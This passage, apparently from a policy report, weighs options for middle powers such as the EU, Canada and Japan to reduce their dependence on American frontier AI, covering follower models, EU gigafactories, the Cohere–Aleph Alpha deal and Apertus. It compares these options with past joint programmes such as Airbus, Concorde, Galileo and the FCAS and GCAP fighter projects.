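Leicht rejects the cheaper option of building a follower model, whether or not the United States keeps selling its best models. If the United States withholds them, a follower will be no use, because a weaker model gives no protection against someone with a much stronger one. Followers would also have less to copy. If the United States keeps selling, middle powers would do better to import its models and spend the money on using them well.

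Most plausible futures lie between these two. Washington might restrict only models with strong hacking abilities, suspend access for a few weeks, or gradually tighten its conditions. A follower is valuable as insurance in all of these cases. The office worker in the earlier comparison saves three hours a week with the best model and two and a half with a weaker one, at €40 an hour. If every American model became unavailable for 18 days, an agency with no substitute would lose about €310 per employee, compared with about €50 if it had the weaker model in reserve.

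As insurance, a model behind the frontier works much better for office work than for cyber defence. Experts convened by the European Commission in July 2026 called non-frontier models "an imperfect substitute", which seems right. Leicht concedes that such models weaken American bargaining power a little, provide secure access for tasks that do not need a frontier model, and can be adapted to confidential data without showing it to a foreign company. He would encourage them through ordinary economic policy, as long as nobody mistakes them for sovereignty.

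Abecassis and colleagues argue that following the leaders becomes more expensive over time, since the leaders reinvest their profits and governments may stop the release of the strongest open-weight models. They say the partnership they propose would be worthwhile even if it missed the frontier, because it would produce trained people, data and infrastructure. But they also say that only frontier-level models would reduce dependence. A government that thinks parity unlikely should therefore compare the project's cost with the cost of getting the trained people, data and infrastructure directly.

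A European follower also has to improve on the Chinese open-weight models, which are free to download and only months behind the frontier. Its advantages would be trust and control over future versions, which may justify spending a few billion euros but would not justify Leicht's budget.

Silicon Continent's *The smart second mover* uses similar language for a different strategy, in which Europe stops trying to build foundation models and becomes a fast and skilful user of them, much as America and Germany once applied British inventions. That strategy would leave Europe without insurance. Caffarra (2026), in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, warns that if Europe is convinced it must have the latest American models, it will accept almost any terms to get them, including energy and permitting favours for hyperscalers. Even a mediocre follower model would put some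 limit on those concessions.

### Another entrant in the race

A new frontier developer could make AI more dangerous by adding to competitive pressure. A company that leads its nearest rival by six months can spend an extra month on safety tests and still be five months ahead. If a new entrant narrows the lead to one month, the same tests take up the whole lead. Caudron, in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, objects to the reasoning that "if we don't build it, someone else will", and wants Europe to aim for the most useful models rather than the most powerful ones.

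Supporters reply that a public laboratory would behave differently. CFG argues that a non-profit is shielded from commercial pressure to "release or perish". Abecassis and colleagues hope that a responsible project would attract scarce researchers, forcing other laboratories to become more responsible to keep their staff. Anthropic has long given a similar reason for working at the frontier, and it is now one of the strongest competitors there.

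Even without a profit motive, the project would also face political pressure. President Macron told European leaders in December 2026, "We can win this race", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. A project that had spent hundreds of billions of public money and promised a frontier model by a certain date would have strong reasons not to delay it. In its early years, the project would be too far behind to make other developers hurry. That risk would grow as it caught up, which is also when its supporters would least want to slow down. A project that stayed behind the leaders would add less pressure, because it would not threaten to overtake them.

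Middle powers can influence safety without building a frontier model. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for research proposals, says AI will be safer if more democracies shape it. The roles it lists for them include evaluating models independently and verifying agreements between the great powers. A government with its own frontier developer might be less trusted as a neutral verifier.

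Ownership would create a conflict of interest inside the EU as well. The Commission would be helping to fund the developer, while its own AI Office can order a dangerous model off the European market. An outside tester with access guaranteed in the founding treaty would reduce that conflict. If Britain stayed out of the project, its AI Security Institute would be an obvious candidate.

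## Joint investment below the frontier: computing centres, companies and industrial AI

Middle powers that cannot afford to match the leading American laboratories can still pool money for less ambitious assets. They can build computing centres, buy shares in AI companies, publish open models, or develop AI for factories and power grids. Each of these investments would keep some services running through a cut-off like the one in June 2026. But many of the projects that politicians cite as cooperation are national. In a joint project, at least two governments share the cost, and each gets a right to use the results that the others cannot revoke.

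### The EU's gigafactories

On 30 July 2026 the EU invited bids to build up to seven "AI gigafactories", data centres large enough to train advanced models. Four would have at least 75,000 AI processors each and three at least 100,000, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). All seven together would have at least 600,000, a fifth of the roughly 3 million processors in Leicht's $500 billion plan. The most advanced of the EU's existing "AI factories" will have up to 25,000, which the Council of the EU considers enough only for mid-range models.

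Governments will mostly be customers of these centres. Industry-led consortia will build and run them, while EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing agency, and several of its participating states buy computing time. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) describes the public money as an "anchor customer", which reduces the risk for private investors. Eighteen member states have signed the joint purchasing agreement, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*. The agreement is an example of the joint purchasing that advocates want, though only inside the EU.

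The plan combines up to €10 billion of public money, roughly half of it from the EU budget, with at least €20 billion from investors. Little of the public money is certain. Open Future puts the firm EU commitment at around €1 billion, which member states are expected to match. Most of the public money would come from the EU budget that starts in 2028.

The EU first announced the gigafactories in February 2025 as part of InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for the gigafactories. Brookings concludes that the public commitment has since shrunk, which may be too harsh because "mobilise" usually covers private money as well. The total for the gigafactories has grown to €30 billion, but the number of sites has also grown, from five to seven, so the average budget per site has risen only slightly, from €4 billion to about €4.3 billion. The Oxford Martin memo puts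 the cost of a leading computing cluster in 2028 at $20.6 billion, about four times as much.

The budget also looks tight for the number of chips. If investors put in only the minimum, the plan provides €50,000, or about $58,000, for each chip and its share of the building. Leicht's figure of $275–300 billion for 3 million chips and their data centres works out at more than $90,000 per chip. Both figures are rough, but the gap suggests the consortia will need more private money, cheaper chips or fewer sites.

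EuroHPC has already postponed the deadline for bids from 12 November 2026 to 3 December for one part of the tender and to 4 February 2027 for the other. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that member states needed more time to finish their budget procedures. The winners should start operating within 18 months of selection, so the later group is unlikely to open before the second half of 2028.

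The gigafactories would protect Europe well against the loss of an American cloud service. A hospital, for example, could move its programs to a European site and run a downloaded model there. The gigafactories would offer much less protection against losing access to American chips. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with three American companies, AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, to help secure processors, according to european.cloud (2026). Under the export rule that the US government drafted and withdrew in March 2026, even the smallest gigafactory would have needed government-to-government assurances.

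### Canada joins the European supercomputer network

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) is the best working example of shared public computing. It pools EU and national money to buy supercomputers, then gives researchers and companies time on them. It has spent heavily by public standards, with €2.6 billion going into 19 AI factories in 16 countries, according to a EuroHPC presentation.

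Canada joined the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking as its 39th participating state on 30 October 2026 (EuroHPC JU, *Canada Becomes the 39th Participating State of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking*, 2026). The main attraction is JUPITER, a German supercomputer that cost the EU and Germany €500 million, according to EUbusiness. *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) promises access for Canadian researchers, innovators and businesses. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called it "a compute power no one can build alone".

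Canadians still have to apply for time on JUPITER (McLauchlan, 2026, *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*). That process suits a university planning a two-month experiment, but it would not help a Canadian tax office that lost its AI service and needed replacement capacity within hours. A shared centre can protect members against losing AI services only if they agree in advance who gets priority in an emergency and how much capacity the operator must free.

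In return, Canada could offer the use of a public AI supercomputer that it is planning under a C$890 million programme. Solomon told McLauchlan that the machine could join the European network. Sites on the two continents could then back each other up. The connection between them also matters because about 80% of Canada's internet traffic passes through the United States. Canada and the EU have agreed to take the first steps towards a direct transatlantic cable.

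EuroHPC's membership rules may be more valuable than JUPITER. The gigafactories are meant to serve users in all participating states, which now appear to include Canada. That would give a country outside the EU access to the largest public computing project in Europe without a new treaty. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could ask for similar terms.

### Cohere, Aleph Alpha and two governments

Buying shares in a company can secure existing skills and products faster than building a laboratory. Cohere, the Toronto developer, announced in April 2026 that it would combine with Aleph Alpha, a German company that makes specialised models for businesses and public agencies. They signed the agreement on 16 September. According to *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Soltys, 2026), the new company will keep Cohere's name, have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, and employ more than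 1,000 people. The companies expected to complete the deal by the end of the year if regulators approved.

Cohere and Aleph Alpha call their deal a merger, though Cohere's shareholders will own about 90% of the combined company. Press reports value that company at around $20 billion, more than 80 times the 2025 revenue of $240 million that Deutscher (2026) reports for Cohere in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*. Investors are evidently paying for expected demand for sovereign AI. The same expectation helped Mistral raise €3 billion in September at a valuation of €21 billion.

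Schwarz Group, the German owner of the supermarket chain Lidl, has promised Cohere €500 million. Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026) says the company formed by Cohere's merger with Aleph Alpha will offer its services on Schwarz's cloud, STACKIT. A German agency could therefore buy a Canadian-German model on a German cloud, with no American company selling either. The Next Web's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce merger in Berlin* reported that the German government is set to be an anchor customer.

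On 29 October Canada announced that it would invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, or about US$1.14 billion in the conversion given by Chang (2026), in *Canada invests CAD1.6 billion in Cohere to build AI independence*. Ottawa will pay in stages and check progress along the way. In return, according to Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026), Cohere must:

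- create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada by 2030;
- commit at least C$1.7 billion to more computing infrastructure in Canada by the same year;
- keep its Canadian incorporation and headquarters;
- continue to work with the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

These terms mostly concern jobs and location. They do not guarantee that the Canadian government would get service in a shortage, or a copy of the models if the company fails. A Canadian headquarters does not guarantee Canadian control either. DeepMind, for example, stayed in London after Google bought it. At a valuation of $20 billion, Canada's money would buy a stake of roughly 6%, normally too little to stop a sale. A special share that let both governments veto a change of control, and a licence to keep running the models whatever happened to the company, would protect them better.

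The deal is also less joint than its two headquarters suggest, because Canada is becoming a shareholder while Germany is mainly a customer. Formal cooperation between the two countries has so far produced more declarations than money. They launched a Digital Alliance in December 2025, and in February 2026 they signed a declaration on AI and founded a Sovereign Technology Alliance to work with trusted partners on computing power, research and skills. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) sets out these aims but gives no budget. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, has argued that neither Canada nor Europe has the scale to compete alone, The Logic reported.

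France and Germany have a comparable plan with Mistral and the German software company SAP to put AI into public administration between 2026 and 2030. The governments and companies were due to sign a binding agreement on governance and financing by mid-2026, according to Germany's digital ministry, BMDS. Such a contract could help a supplier more than another declaration would, because it would bring in paying customers.

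### Apertus

Switzerland has shown how a country can share a model without first negotiating a joint programme. In September 2025, the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open-weight model with versions of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They also published the training methods and documented the training data, information that most open-weight developers do not disclose.

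Public AI, a non-profit project, offers Apertus to the public using computing power from partners in several countries. If one partner withdrew, the others could carry on. The larger version of Apertus takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a single server with a few AI processors can run it. Serving a whole civil service would take many servers, but far fewer than training a new model would.

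Of the projects under way, Apertus is probably the hardest to switch off. Its openness also makes it easier for others to continue the work if the Swiss stop, whereas a country that relies on Chinese open-weight models usually has to wait for the next release. But Apertus was well behind the leading models when it appeared, and a ministry would notice the difference in coding or complex analysis. It would serve best as a fallback for translation, summaries and routine letters.

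Switzerland paid for the training and other countries help to serve the model. Partners in a joint successor could share the training costs too, and each could contribute data in its own languages. They would also need to agree on when to update the model, because without updates it would soon stop being useful as a fallback.

### National projects that could become joint

Noetra often appears in arguments for a middle-power coalition, but it is a Japanese project. A state agency selected it, and its 44 investors include MUFG Bank. Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda are among the companies involved in its research. According to Brookings, Noetra aims to have a model that handles several kinds of data around the 2028 financial year and one designed for robots around 2030.

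In South Korea's Sovereign AI Foundation Model project, domestic consortia compete for public support. The project's rules show how hard it is to define independence. In January 2026 the science ministry eliminated Naver, one of the country's largest internet companies, after finding that its model reused a trained component from a Chinese model. The project has still produced results. The ministry says Epoch AI added four Korean models from the first half of 2026 to its list of notable models.

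Britain's Sovereign AI unit has up to £500 million to support British AI companies and research. A successful British start-up might sell to Canada or Japan, but their governments would have no more claim on it than on any other foreign supplier.

Each project could become joint without starting again. Brookings suggests building a first common project around Noetra's work, with purchase commitments from the participating governments and companies. Germany, for example, could pay part of the cost and contribute data from its factories in exchange for a permanent right to use and adapt the models. South Korea could let a foreign partner join one of its consortia on the same terms. The British unit could invest alongside Canadian and European funds and make its support conditional on continued supply to all three. The host country would have to give up some control, which may be why none of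 the projects began as joint ones.

### The case for industrial AI

Brookings argues that a coalition should put most of its effort into AI that controls physical systems. American platforms dominate office software and general-purpose models but are less established in factories, railways and hospitals. Japanese, Korean and European companies could use federated training to build a shared model from their operating data without handing the raw data to competitors.

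A coalition has a better chance of selling to industrial customers now than in five years, because changing suppliers becomes slow and costly once a factory has trained its staff on one company's platform and stored years of data in it.

Competition from China, which has about 2 million industrial robots in operation, is the obvious problem. Chinese manufacturers can spread their development costs over a much larger market, and their machines generate more data, which may erode Japan and Germany's current advantage. Brookings accepts that middle powers would lose a contest on scale or price, so it proposes that they sell to grids, ports and other buyers whose regulators might reject a Chinese controller however cheap it was.

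That market is plausible, but probably small and expensive. It depends on governments continuing to pay more for a trusted supplier, even when budgets are tight. A worse problem is that buyers who distrust China can still choose American suppliers. Many grid operators that refused a Chinese control system, for example, would buy an American one. The coalition would then have kept out China but become more dependent on the United States. American suppliers are also harder to exclude lawfully, because the WTO procurement agreement protects them but not Chinese suppliers.

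Noetra plans to train on about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin processors, so the United States could delay or stop the project by refusing an export licence. Brookings concedes this and proposes stockpiling chips, supporting manufacturers such as Japan's Rapidus and South Korea's Samsung, and designing simpler processors for running finished models.

An embargo would be most dangerous before the chips arrive, because once Noetra has them it could finish its training. A robot that runs its own model on board also does not need a data centre in Virginia, so factories could keep working while the coalition looked for new training hardware. Industrial AI can therefore withstand a sudden cut-off better than an office assistant hosted abroad, if buyers insist on machines that work offline.

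Money may be the tighter limit. Brookings admits the most plausible European and national funding instruments offer only tens of billions, far short of the several hundred billion dollars it thinks necessary. A common European bond could close some of the gap, but new EU borrowing on that scale needs unanimous agreement among member states. A coalition would do better to start with one or two uses, such as rail maintenance or grid control, and expand only if customers buy the results.

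### Owning the building is not enough

A government can own a data centre and still lose the service it runs there. Suppose France and Canada jointly own a site with 50,000 Nvidia processors. If the site hosts an American company's closed model, the US government could order the company to withdraw the model, leaving the site idle. The service would continue if the site ran an open model such as Switzerland's Apertus. But the processors will wear out or become outdated within a few years, and Nvidia may have to stop supplying replacements and software updates well before then.

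| Asset | What survives a cut-off by the United States | What others can still withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Shared computing centre | Installed chips and downloaded models | New chips, software updates and closed models |
| Stake in a company | Models that customers run themselves | Chips to train the next model; continued supply, if a foreign owner takes over |
| Open model | Every downloaded copy | Chips to run it on; new versions, if only the original developer can make them |
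| Industrial AI | Machines that work offline | Chips for training; foreign components and updates |

In each case the owner gains time more than independence. That time is still valuable, since the June suspension lasted 18 days and a stock of working chips would last years. This suggests that a coalition should first secure a downloadable model and enough machines to run it, then pay for people who can maintain both. Without the model and the people, even a very large data centre may depend on a foreign company from the first day.

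### Spending the money on adoption instead

Leicht and Ball would spend less on any of this and more on adapting foreign AI to local needs. The case is strong on ordinary economic grounds. If the EU spent the gigafactories' €10 billion of public money on adoption, at €1,000 per worker for a year, it would reach 10 million workers. If each saved only one hour a week, worth €40, over 45 working weeks, the gain would be €18 billion in the first year.

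An 18-day cut-off would cost these workers about €1 billion, which is small by comparison. Adoption would still be worthwhile even if this happened every year. The result depends on workers saving the hour, which poor training or unsuitable software could easily prevent, but the gigafactories could also fall short of expectations.

Adoption also increases what a supplier state can demand. A country that gains €18 billion a year from American AI might make concessions worth nearly that much to keep it. If it had a weaker model ready that preserved five-sixths of the benefit, as in the earlier office example, it would lose only €3 billion a year by refusing, and Washington would have less bargaining power. A modest fallback therefore becomes more valuable as the country gains more from AI.

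The two policies compete less than their advocates suggest, because a fallback for office work needs far less computing power than training a frontier model. A government could spend most of the money on adoption and a small part on reserve capacity, ideally shared with countries that are unlikely to need it at the same time. An American order covering all foreigners would remove the savings from sharing, because every member would need the reserve at once. Members would then have to ration it, putting hospitals and emergency services ahead of routine office work.

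## What earlier joint development programmes achieved

Advocates of pooled investment in AI often cite Airbus as proof that it can work. Taylor and Tan, in *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, propose an "Airbus for AI", an international laboratory that would train a family of open models for others to build on. They think companies such as Mistral and Cohere could then move up to 70% of their spending on basic training to adapting and distributing models. Leicht proposes a much larger plan, with an ownership structure borrowed from Airbus.

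European governments have paid for Concorde, the Galileo satellites, a fighter that France and Germany abandoned in June 2026, and a cloud project that never delivered a cloud service. Useful points of comparison are who paid, who was responsible for delivery, who was obliged to buy, how the cost compared with the plan, how the dominant supplier responded, and whether dependence on that supplier fell.

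### Airbus

Aircraft-making in the mid-1960s was about as lopsided as AI is now. The United States had 82% of the non-communist world's aerospace output, Britain 7.4% and France 3.7%, according to Lynch and Johnman's *Technological Non-Co-operation*. In February 1965 Britain proposed building a wide-bodied airliner with France. Prime Minister Harold Wilson presented such projects to President de Gaulle as a way to depend less on the United States, and hoped they would also ease Britain's entry into the European Economic Community. West Germany joined the talks in 1966.

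In June 1966 the American companies Boeing and Douglas responded by proposing to build an "Atlantic Airbus" with French and German firms. The Germans were enthusiastic, while the French wanted to keep the offer in reserve. The offer came to nothing, but it made the British suspect that their partners might go ahead without them.

Britain left the Airbus programme in 1969. The manufacturers expected governments to pay the launch costs, subsidise production and carry the commercial risk. They needed to sell 300 aircraft to break even, and British officials did not believe they could. Britain also wanted Rolls-Royce engines, whereas France preferred an American design. A French study later called the withdrawal "one of the stupidest industrial policy decisions" a British government had made. Airbus eventually delivered more than 500 of its first model, the A300, so the officials had underestimated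 sales, but they were right that the programme would be a poor commercial investment for years.

France and West Germany founded Airbus Industrie in 1970. The national companies built the parts, and Airbus Industrie sold and supported the finished aircraft, so an airline had one organisation to hold responsible. Britain's Hawker Siddeley kept making the wings as a subcontractor, and Britain rejoined by buying a 20% share in 1979.

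Government loans probably contributed more to the success of Airbus than customers' binding initial orders, which Brookings cites as one reason for it. Those orders were small. Air France's first firm order was for six aircraft, or 2% of the number needed to break even. The manufacturers repaid the loans out of sales, so if an aircraft sold badly, taxpayers bore much of the loss.

Airbus needed that patience because the A300, which entered service in 1974, received hardly any orders during much of 1976 and 1977, and finished aircraft stood unsold. Airbus won its first big American customer, Eastern Air Lines, by lending it four aircraft for six months, after which Eastern bought 23. Airbus first delivered more airliners than Boeing in a year in 2003. The American manufacturers' trade body, the Aerospace Industries Association (1989), acknowledged that government support had helped Airbus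 to compete by offering new technology.

The US government brought its strongest legal challenge at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2004, after Airbus had caught up. The EU brought a case over American support for Boeing. Both sides won in part. The WTO allowed the United States to put tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year, and the EU to put them on about $4 billion of American goods. In 2021 the two sides agreed to suspend these tariffs for five years.

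Economists disagree about whether the subsidies paid off. Richard Baldwin and Paul Krugman estimated in 1988 that the A300 had helped airlines and hurt Boeing, with an uncertain net effect on Europe. In 1995 Damien Neven and Paul Seabright were more favourable, but thought Europe had gained mostly by taking profits from American manufacturers, not by making aircraft much cheaper. Such estimates depend heavily on guesses about what Boeing would have charged without a European rival, and on how much a government should discount profits made decades later.

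Airlines became less dependent on American manufacturers, but Airbus continued to rely on American parts. The first A300s flew with General Electric engines. When the United States withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, it revoked the licences that Airbus needed to sell Iran aircraft with American components. Iran's national airline had ordered about 100 Airbus aircraft and received three. A European AI developer that trains on Nvidia processors would be similarly vulnerable.

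### Concorde

In 1962 Britain and France agreed to build Concorde, a supersonic airliner. Their treaty required them to share the work, the spending and the proceeds of sales equally, according to the text in Heritage Concorde's *1962 Concorde Treaty*. Sud Aviation, the French company that later worked on the A300, was one of Concorde's main builders, so national habits cannot explain why the A300 succeeded and Concorde failed.

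The international treaty on Concorde had no break clause that would let a partner leave, and it did not define how far costs had to rise before the project counted as a new design, as a British minister confirmed to Parliament (Hansard, 1973). When a new Labour government tried to cancel Concorde in 1964, it found that the treaty was binding and that it might face heavy penalties. *A Treaty too Far?* (Johnman and Lynch, 2002) reports that ministers heard that leaving was likely to cost more than continuing.

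The two governments had expected to spend around £150–170 million on development. By January 1970 the estimate was £730 million, of which Britain's share was £350 million, according to Hansard. Inflation accounts for part of the increase, but not most of it. No foreign airline was obliged to buy. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options in 1973, and only 14 aircraft entered commercial service, all with the two national airlines.

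The treaty, the money already spent and the jobs at stake all helped the project survive. A speaker in the House of Lords put the development cost at £535 million, of which £405 million had been spent (Hansard, 1974). These figures must be for Britain's share alone, since the joint estimate was already higher in 1970. Cancelling in 1974 would have saved at most about a quarter of Britain's development bill. Tony Benn, the minister responsible, later told FlightGlobal that officials still wanted to cancel, and that it took more than a year to stop them by pointing to a quarter of a million jobs. The lack of an exit clause did the most damage in 1964, when most of the money was still unspent.

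Concorde faced no direct American competition, because Congress stopped funding a supersonic airliner in 1971. But airlines mostly wanted larger and cheaper aircraft, which they kept buying from Boeing, and Europe was no less dependent on American manufacturers than before.

### Galileo

Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, is the closest parallel to what middle powers want from AI. European drivers, ships and armies relied on the Global Positioning System (GPS), which the US military runs and could degrade or cut off. GPS was free and worked well, so the main reason to build a European system was to have control over it.

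The United States objected to Galileo. In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, then deputy defence secretary, wrote to European defence ministers about the risk to NATO operations. The Pentagon worried that one of Galileo's signals would overlap with a new American military signal, so that it could not jam Galileo's in wartime without disrupting its own. The two sides settled the dispute in 2004, when Europe agreed to change its signal and both agreed to make their civilian services work together. The change had little effect on civilian users and ended most of the American opposition.

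Finding the money was harder. The EU had planned to spend a little over €3 billion and start the service in 2008, with private companies paying about two-thirds of the cost of putting the satellites into orbit. The companies argued over leadership and did not want to bear the risk of competing with a free service. The deal fell through in 2007, and the EU took on the full cost. Initial services began in December 2016, eight years late, and by 2020 the cost was around €10 billion, including some running costs. A European AI model would also have to compete with free ones, because Chinese developers give theirs away.

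Galileo now works well. Its open service is accurate to about a metre, and billions of phones combine its signals with those of GPS. The EU helped create demand by requiring smartphones and new cars' emergency-call systems to be compatible with Galileo. When Galileo failed for about a week in July 2019, most users noticed nothing because their devices fell back on GPS. Galileo would give them similar protection if GPS failed. Europe reduced its dependence on the American service without asking anyone to give it up. Reducing dependence in this way is a more realistic aim for AI than replacing American models.

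Britain's experience with Galileo is less encouraging. As an EU member it had contributed roughly £1 billion, and a British company had built much of the satellites' navigation equipment. After Brexit it lost access to the encrypted signal for governments and armed forces, and the right to do the most sensitive work, because both depended on EU membership rather than on how much a country had paid. Britain set aside £92 million to study a system of its own, then dropped the idea in 2020. Canada would be wise to agree in writing what happens to its access to Europe's supercomputers if it leaves the network.

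### Two fighter aircraft

France and Germany launched the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) in 2017, and Spain joined later. It was meant to replace France's Rafale and the Eurofighters that Germany and Spain fly. The whole programme was valued at $115bn (Singsit, 2026, *Germany, France abandon $115bn new-generation fighter jet programme*). Dassault Aviation, representing France, and Airbus, representing Germany and Spain, argued for years over who would lead the design and how to divide the work.

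On 8 June 2026, four days before the order against Fable 5, France and Germany abandoned the joint fighter jet. A German official said Chancellor Merz and President Macron had concluded that the companies would not be able to reach an agreement, according to AFP's *France, Germany abandon joint fighter jet project* (2026). The governments said they would continue other parts of the programme, including a network connecting aircraft and drones.

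Dassault had less to lose than its partners because it already built the Rafale by itself. France also needed an aircraft that could land on a carrier and deliver nuclear weapons, which Germany did not. France had already left the Eurofighter project in 1985 to build the Rafale, and an Anglo-French combat aircraft project had collapsed in the 1960s. History Today quotes a British magazine's judgement that the planned partnership with France had "suffered a wound that has failed to heal".

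Britain, Italy and Japan have got further with the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP). A joint government agency is the customer, and a single company, Edgewing, is the contractor. BAE Systems, Leonardo and a Japanese company each own a third of Edgewing. *Multibillion-dollar contract secures 'major step forward' for GCAP fighter jet* (Kington, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the agency gave Edgewing an 18-month contract worth £4.6 billion. The partners want the aircraft in service by 2035.

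GCAP also nearly stopped. Britain delayed its defence investment plan for months, and the partners kept work going with a temporary contract worth £686 million. Britain found the money on the day the programme's cash was due to run out, according to Kington (2026), *UK defense plan to unlock fresh GCAP contract before Farnborough Airshow*. Japan's prime minister had reportedly threatened to call off a visit to Britain over the delay. The funding came to £8.6 billion over four years, more than the £6 billion the companies had expected.

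In October Edgewing opened an engineering site in Turin, the first of three (West, 2026, *Edgewing opens first GCAP engineering site in Turin*). The other two will be in Britain and Japan, so forming a common company has not removed the pressure to give every partner a site. At the end of 2026 GCAP is in better shape than FCAS, but it has not yet flown an aircraft, and Eurofighter's history suggests that many of the arguments come later.

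### What each extra partner costs

Work-share is the division of a joint programme's contracts and jobs among the countries that pay for it. European defence programmes often follow a strict version called *juste retour*, or fair return, under which a country that pays 30% of the cost receives 30% of the work. This makes a programme easier to defend in parliament, but it also sends work to companies that are not the cheapest or best, and can lead to several assembly lines where one would do. According to *A Primer to Collaborative Defence Procurement in Europe* (Heuninckx, 2008), the rule can add 33% to 100% to a programme's cost.

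Defence economists have a rule of thumb for how sharing work and reconciling different requirements together affect cost. If one country could develop something alone for C, N countries developing it together will spend about C × √N in total, or C ÷ √N each if they split the bill equally.

Suppose one country could develop an AI system for €4 billion. If the total cost rises with the square root of the number of partners, four countries developing it together would spend €8 billion, or €2 billion each. Four separate national systems would have cost €16 billion.

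The UK National Audit Office's *Maximising the benefits of defence equipment co-operation* (2001) identifies five programmes for which officials had estimated the cost of both a joint and a national version, which allows a rough comparison.

| Partners | Total cost under the rule (national version = 100) | Each partner pays | British estimates of total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 141 | 71 | 141 (armoured vehicle); 143 (Merlin helicopter) |
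| 3 | 173 | 58 | 161 (Tornado aircraft); 179 (frigate) |
| 4 | 200 | 50 | 196 (Eurofighter) |

The match is very close, perhaps suspiciously so. The figures are forecasts made when ministers approved the programmes, not final costs. Britain left the frigate programme in 1999, and the armoured vehicle never went into production. The auditors also warn that nobody can check an estimate for an option the government did not choose, and officials may even have used the rule to produce some of the estimates. Five British forecasts make the rule plausible, but they cannot establish that the exponent is 0.5 rather than, say, 0.7. At 0.7, four countries would each pay 66% of the national cost instead of 50%.

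Critics put the saving much lower, at about 5%, once they count the cost of keeping old equipment in service while countries wait for its replacement. Heuninckx, who worked for OCCAR, a European agency that manages joint defence programmes, considers that figure misleading because national programmes also run late. Hartley and Braddon (2014), in *Collaborative projects and the number of partner nations*, found no evidence that adding partners makes development take longer, though they had limited data. The British auditors found that cooperation itself had delayed programmes by an average of 11 months. The two findings are compatible, since most of the delay may come from having any partner at all.

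Budget overruns are a poor measure of what cooperation costs. The Independent's *Eurofighter crash-lands in audit* blamed work-sharing for an overrun of £662 million and a three-year delay. Yet when the National Audit Office reviewed all of Britain's joint development programmes in 2001, it attributed only £145 million of a £1.3 billion overrun to cooperation. Planners seem to have budgeted for much of the extra cost from the start.

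Programmes also suffer when members change how much they plan to buy. Germany cut its order for an artillery-locating radar from 28 systems to five in 1993, which raised the cost of each by 25%. Renegotiating the programme took 42 months. On the Tornado, Germany's decision to buy 98 fewer aircraft raised Britain's share of the work from 42.5% to 47.7%, so the partners had to divide the contracts again.

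An AI laboratory could avoid some of these costs. Nvidia charges about the same for a processor in any country, and adding Japanese or Polish to a model costs far less than making a fighter suitable for an aircraft carrier. The penalty for working jointly would probably be modest if the members put most of the computing power in one or two places. It could be severe if each member insisted on its own data centre and a share of every training run, because splitting a run between distant sites slows it.

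OCCAR shares work through a compromise, balancing each country's payments and contracts across all its programmes over many years rather than within each one. Under a similar rule, Canada could host a computing centre, Germany could lead on industrial models, and Britain could do the testing. Heuninckx reports that joint programmes have gone best when the companies complemented one another instead of competing. This makes a partnership between a memory manufacturer, a cloud provider and a model developer look more promising than one between three model developers.

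### Gaia-X

France and Germany launched Gaia-X in 2020 to reduce Europe's dependence on American cloud companies. Gaia-X had few expensive contracts to award, so it avoided arguments over them. Its members formed an association to agree common rules that would let many European providers work together as one system. The association also admitted Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which had good reason to join because members could help write the rules and advertise that they followed them.

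Brookings contrasts Gaia-X with Airbus, which had a balance sheet and was responsible for delivering a product. Gaia-X had little capital, and no single organisation had to deliver anything. After years of standards work and pilot projects, it had not produced a European competitor to the hyperscalers. This test is slightly harsh for a standards association, and companies in some industries have used Gaia-X's rules to exchange data. But politicians had promised more than an association could deliver. The EU's gigafactories are better designed in this respect, because a named consortium will have to deliver each one.

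### How far the comparison goes

| Programme | Who paid | Who had to deliver | Who was bound to buy | Cost against plan | Dominant supplier's response | Did dependence fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus | Governments, through loans; companies | Airbus Industrie | A few airlines, for small numbers | Heavy early support; disputed return | Rival offer, then WTO case | Yes, for aircraft; less for engines and parts |
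| Concorde | Two governments | National companies in equal partnership | No foreign airline | More than four times the plan by 1970 | Abandoned its own version | No |
| Galileo | EU, after private financing failed | EU and European Space Agency | Nobody at first; later rules on cars and phones | About three times the plan | Objected, then cooperated | Yes, but Britain lost secure access |
| FCAS fighter | Three governments | Dassault and Airbus, in dispute | Nobody yet | Abandoned before production | Little direct role | No |
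| GCAP | Three governments | Edgewing | Nobody yet | Too early to say | Little direct role | Too early to say |
| Gaia-X | Members and some public grants | Nobody | Nobody | No product to cost | Joined | No |

Clear responsibility for delivery seems to help, but it cannot create a market. Concorde's builders delivered a working aircraft that almost nobody bought. Binding orders look less important than advocates suggest, because Airbus began with very few and Galileo with none. Both received public money through years of poor results. Concorde did too, so continued funding is valuable only if people eventually want the product, and a government cannot easily tell in the fifth year whether they will.

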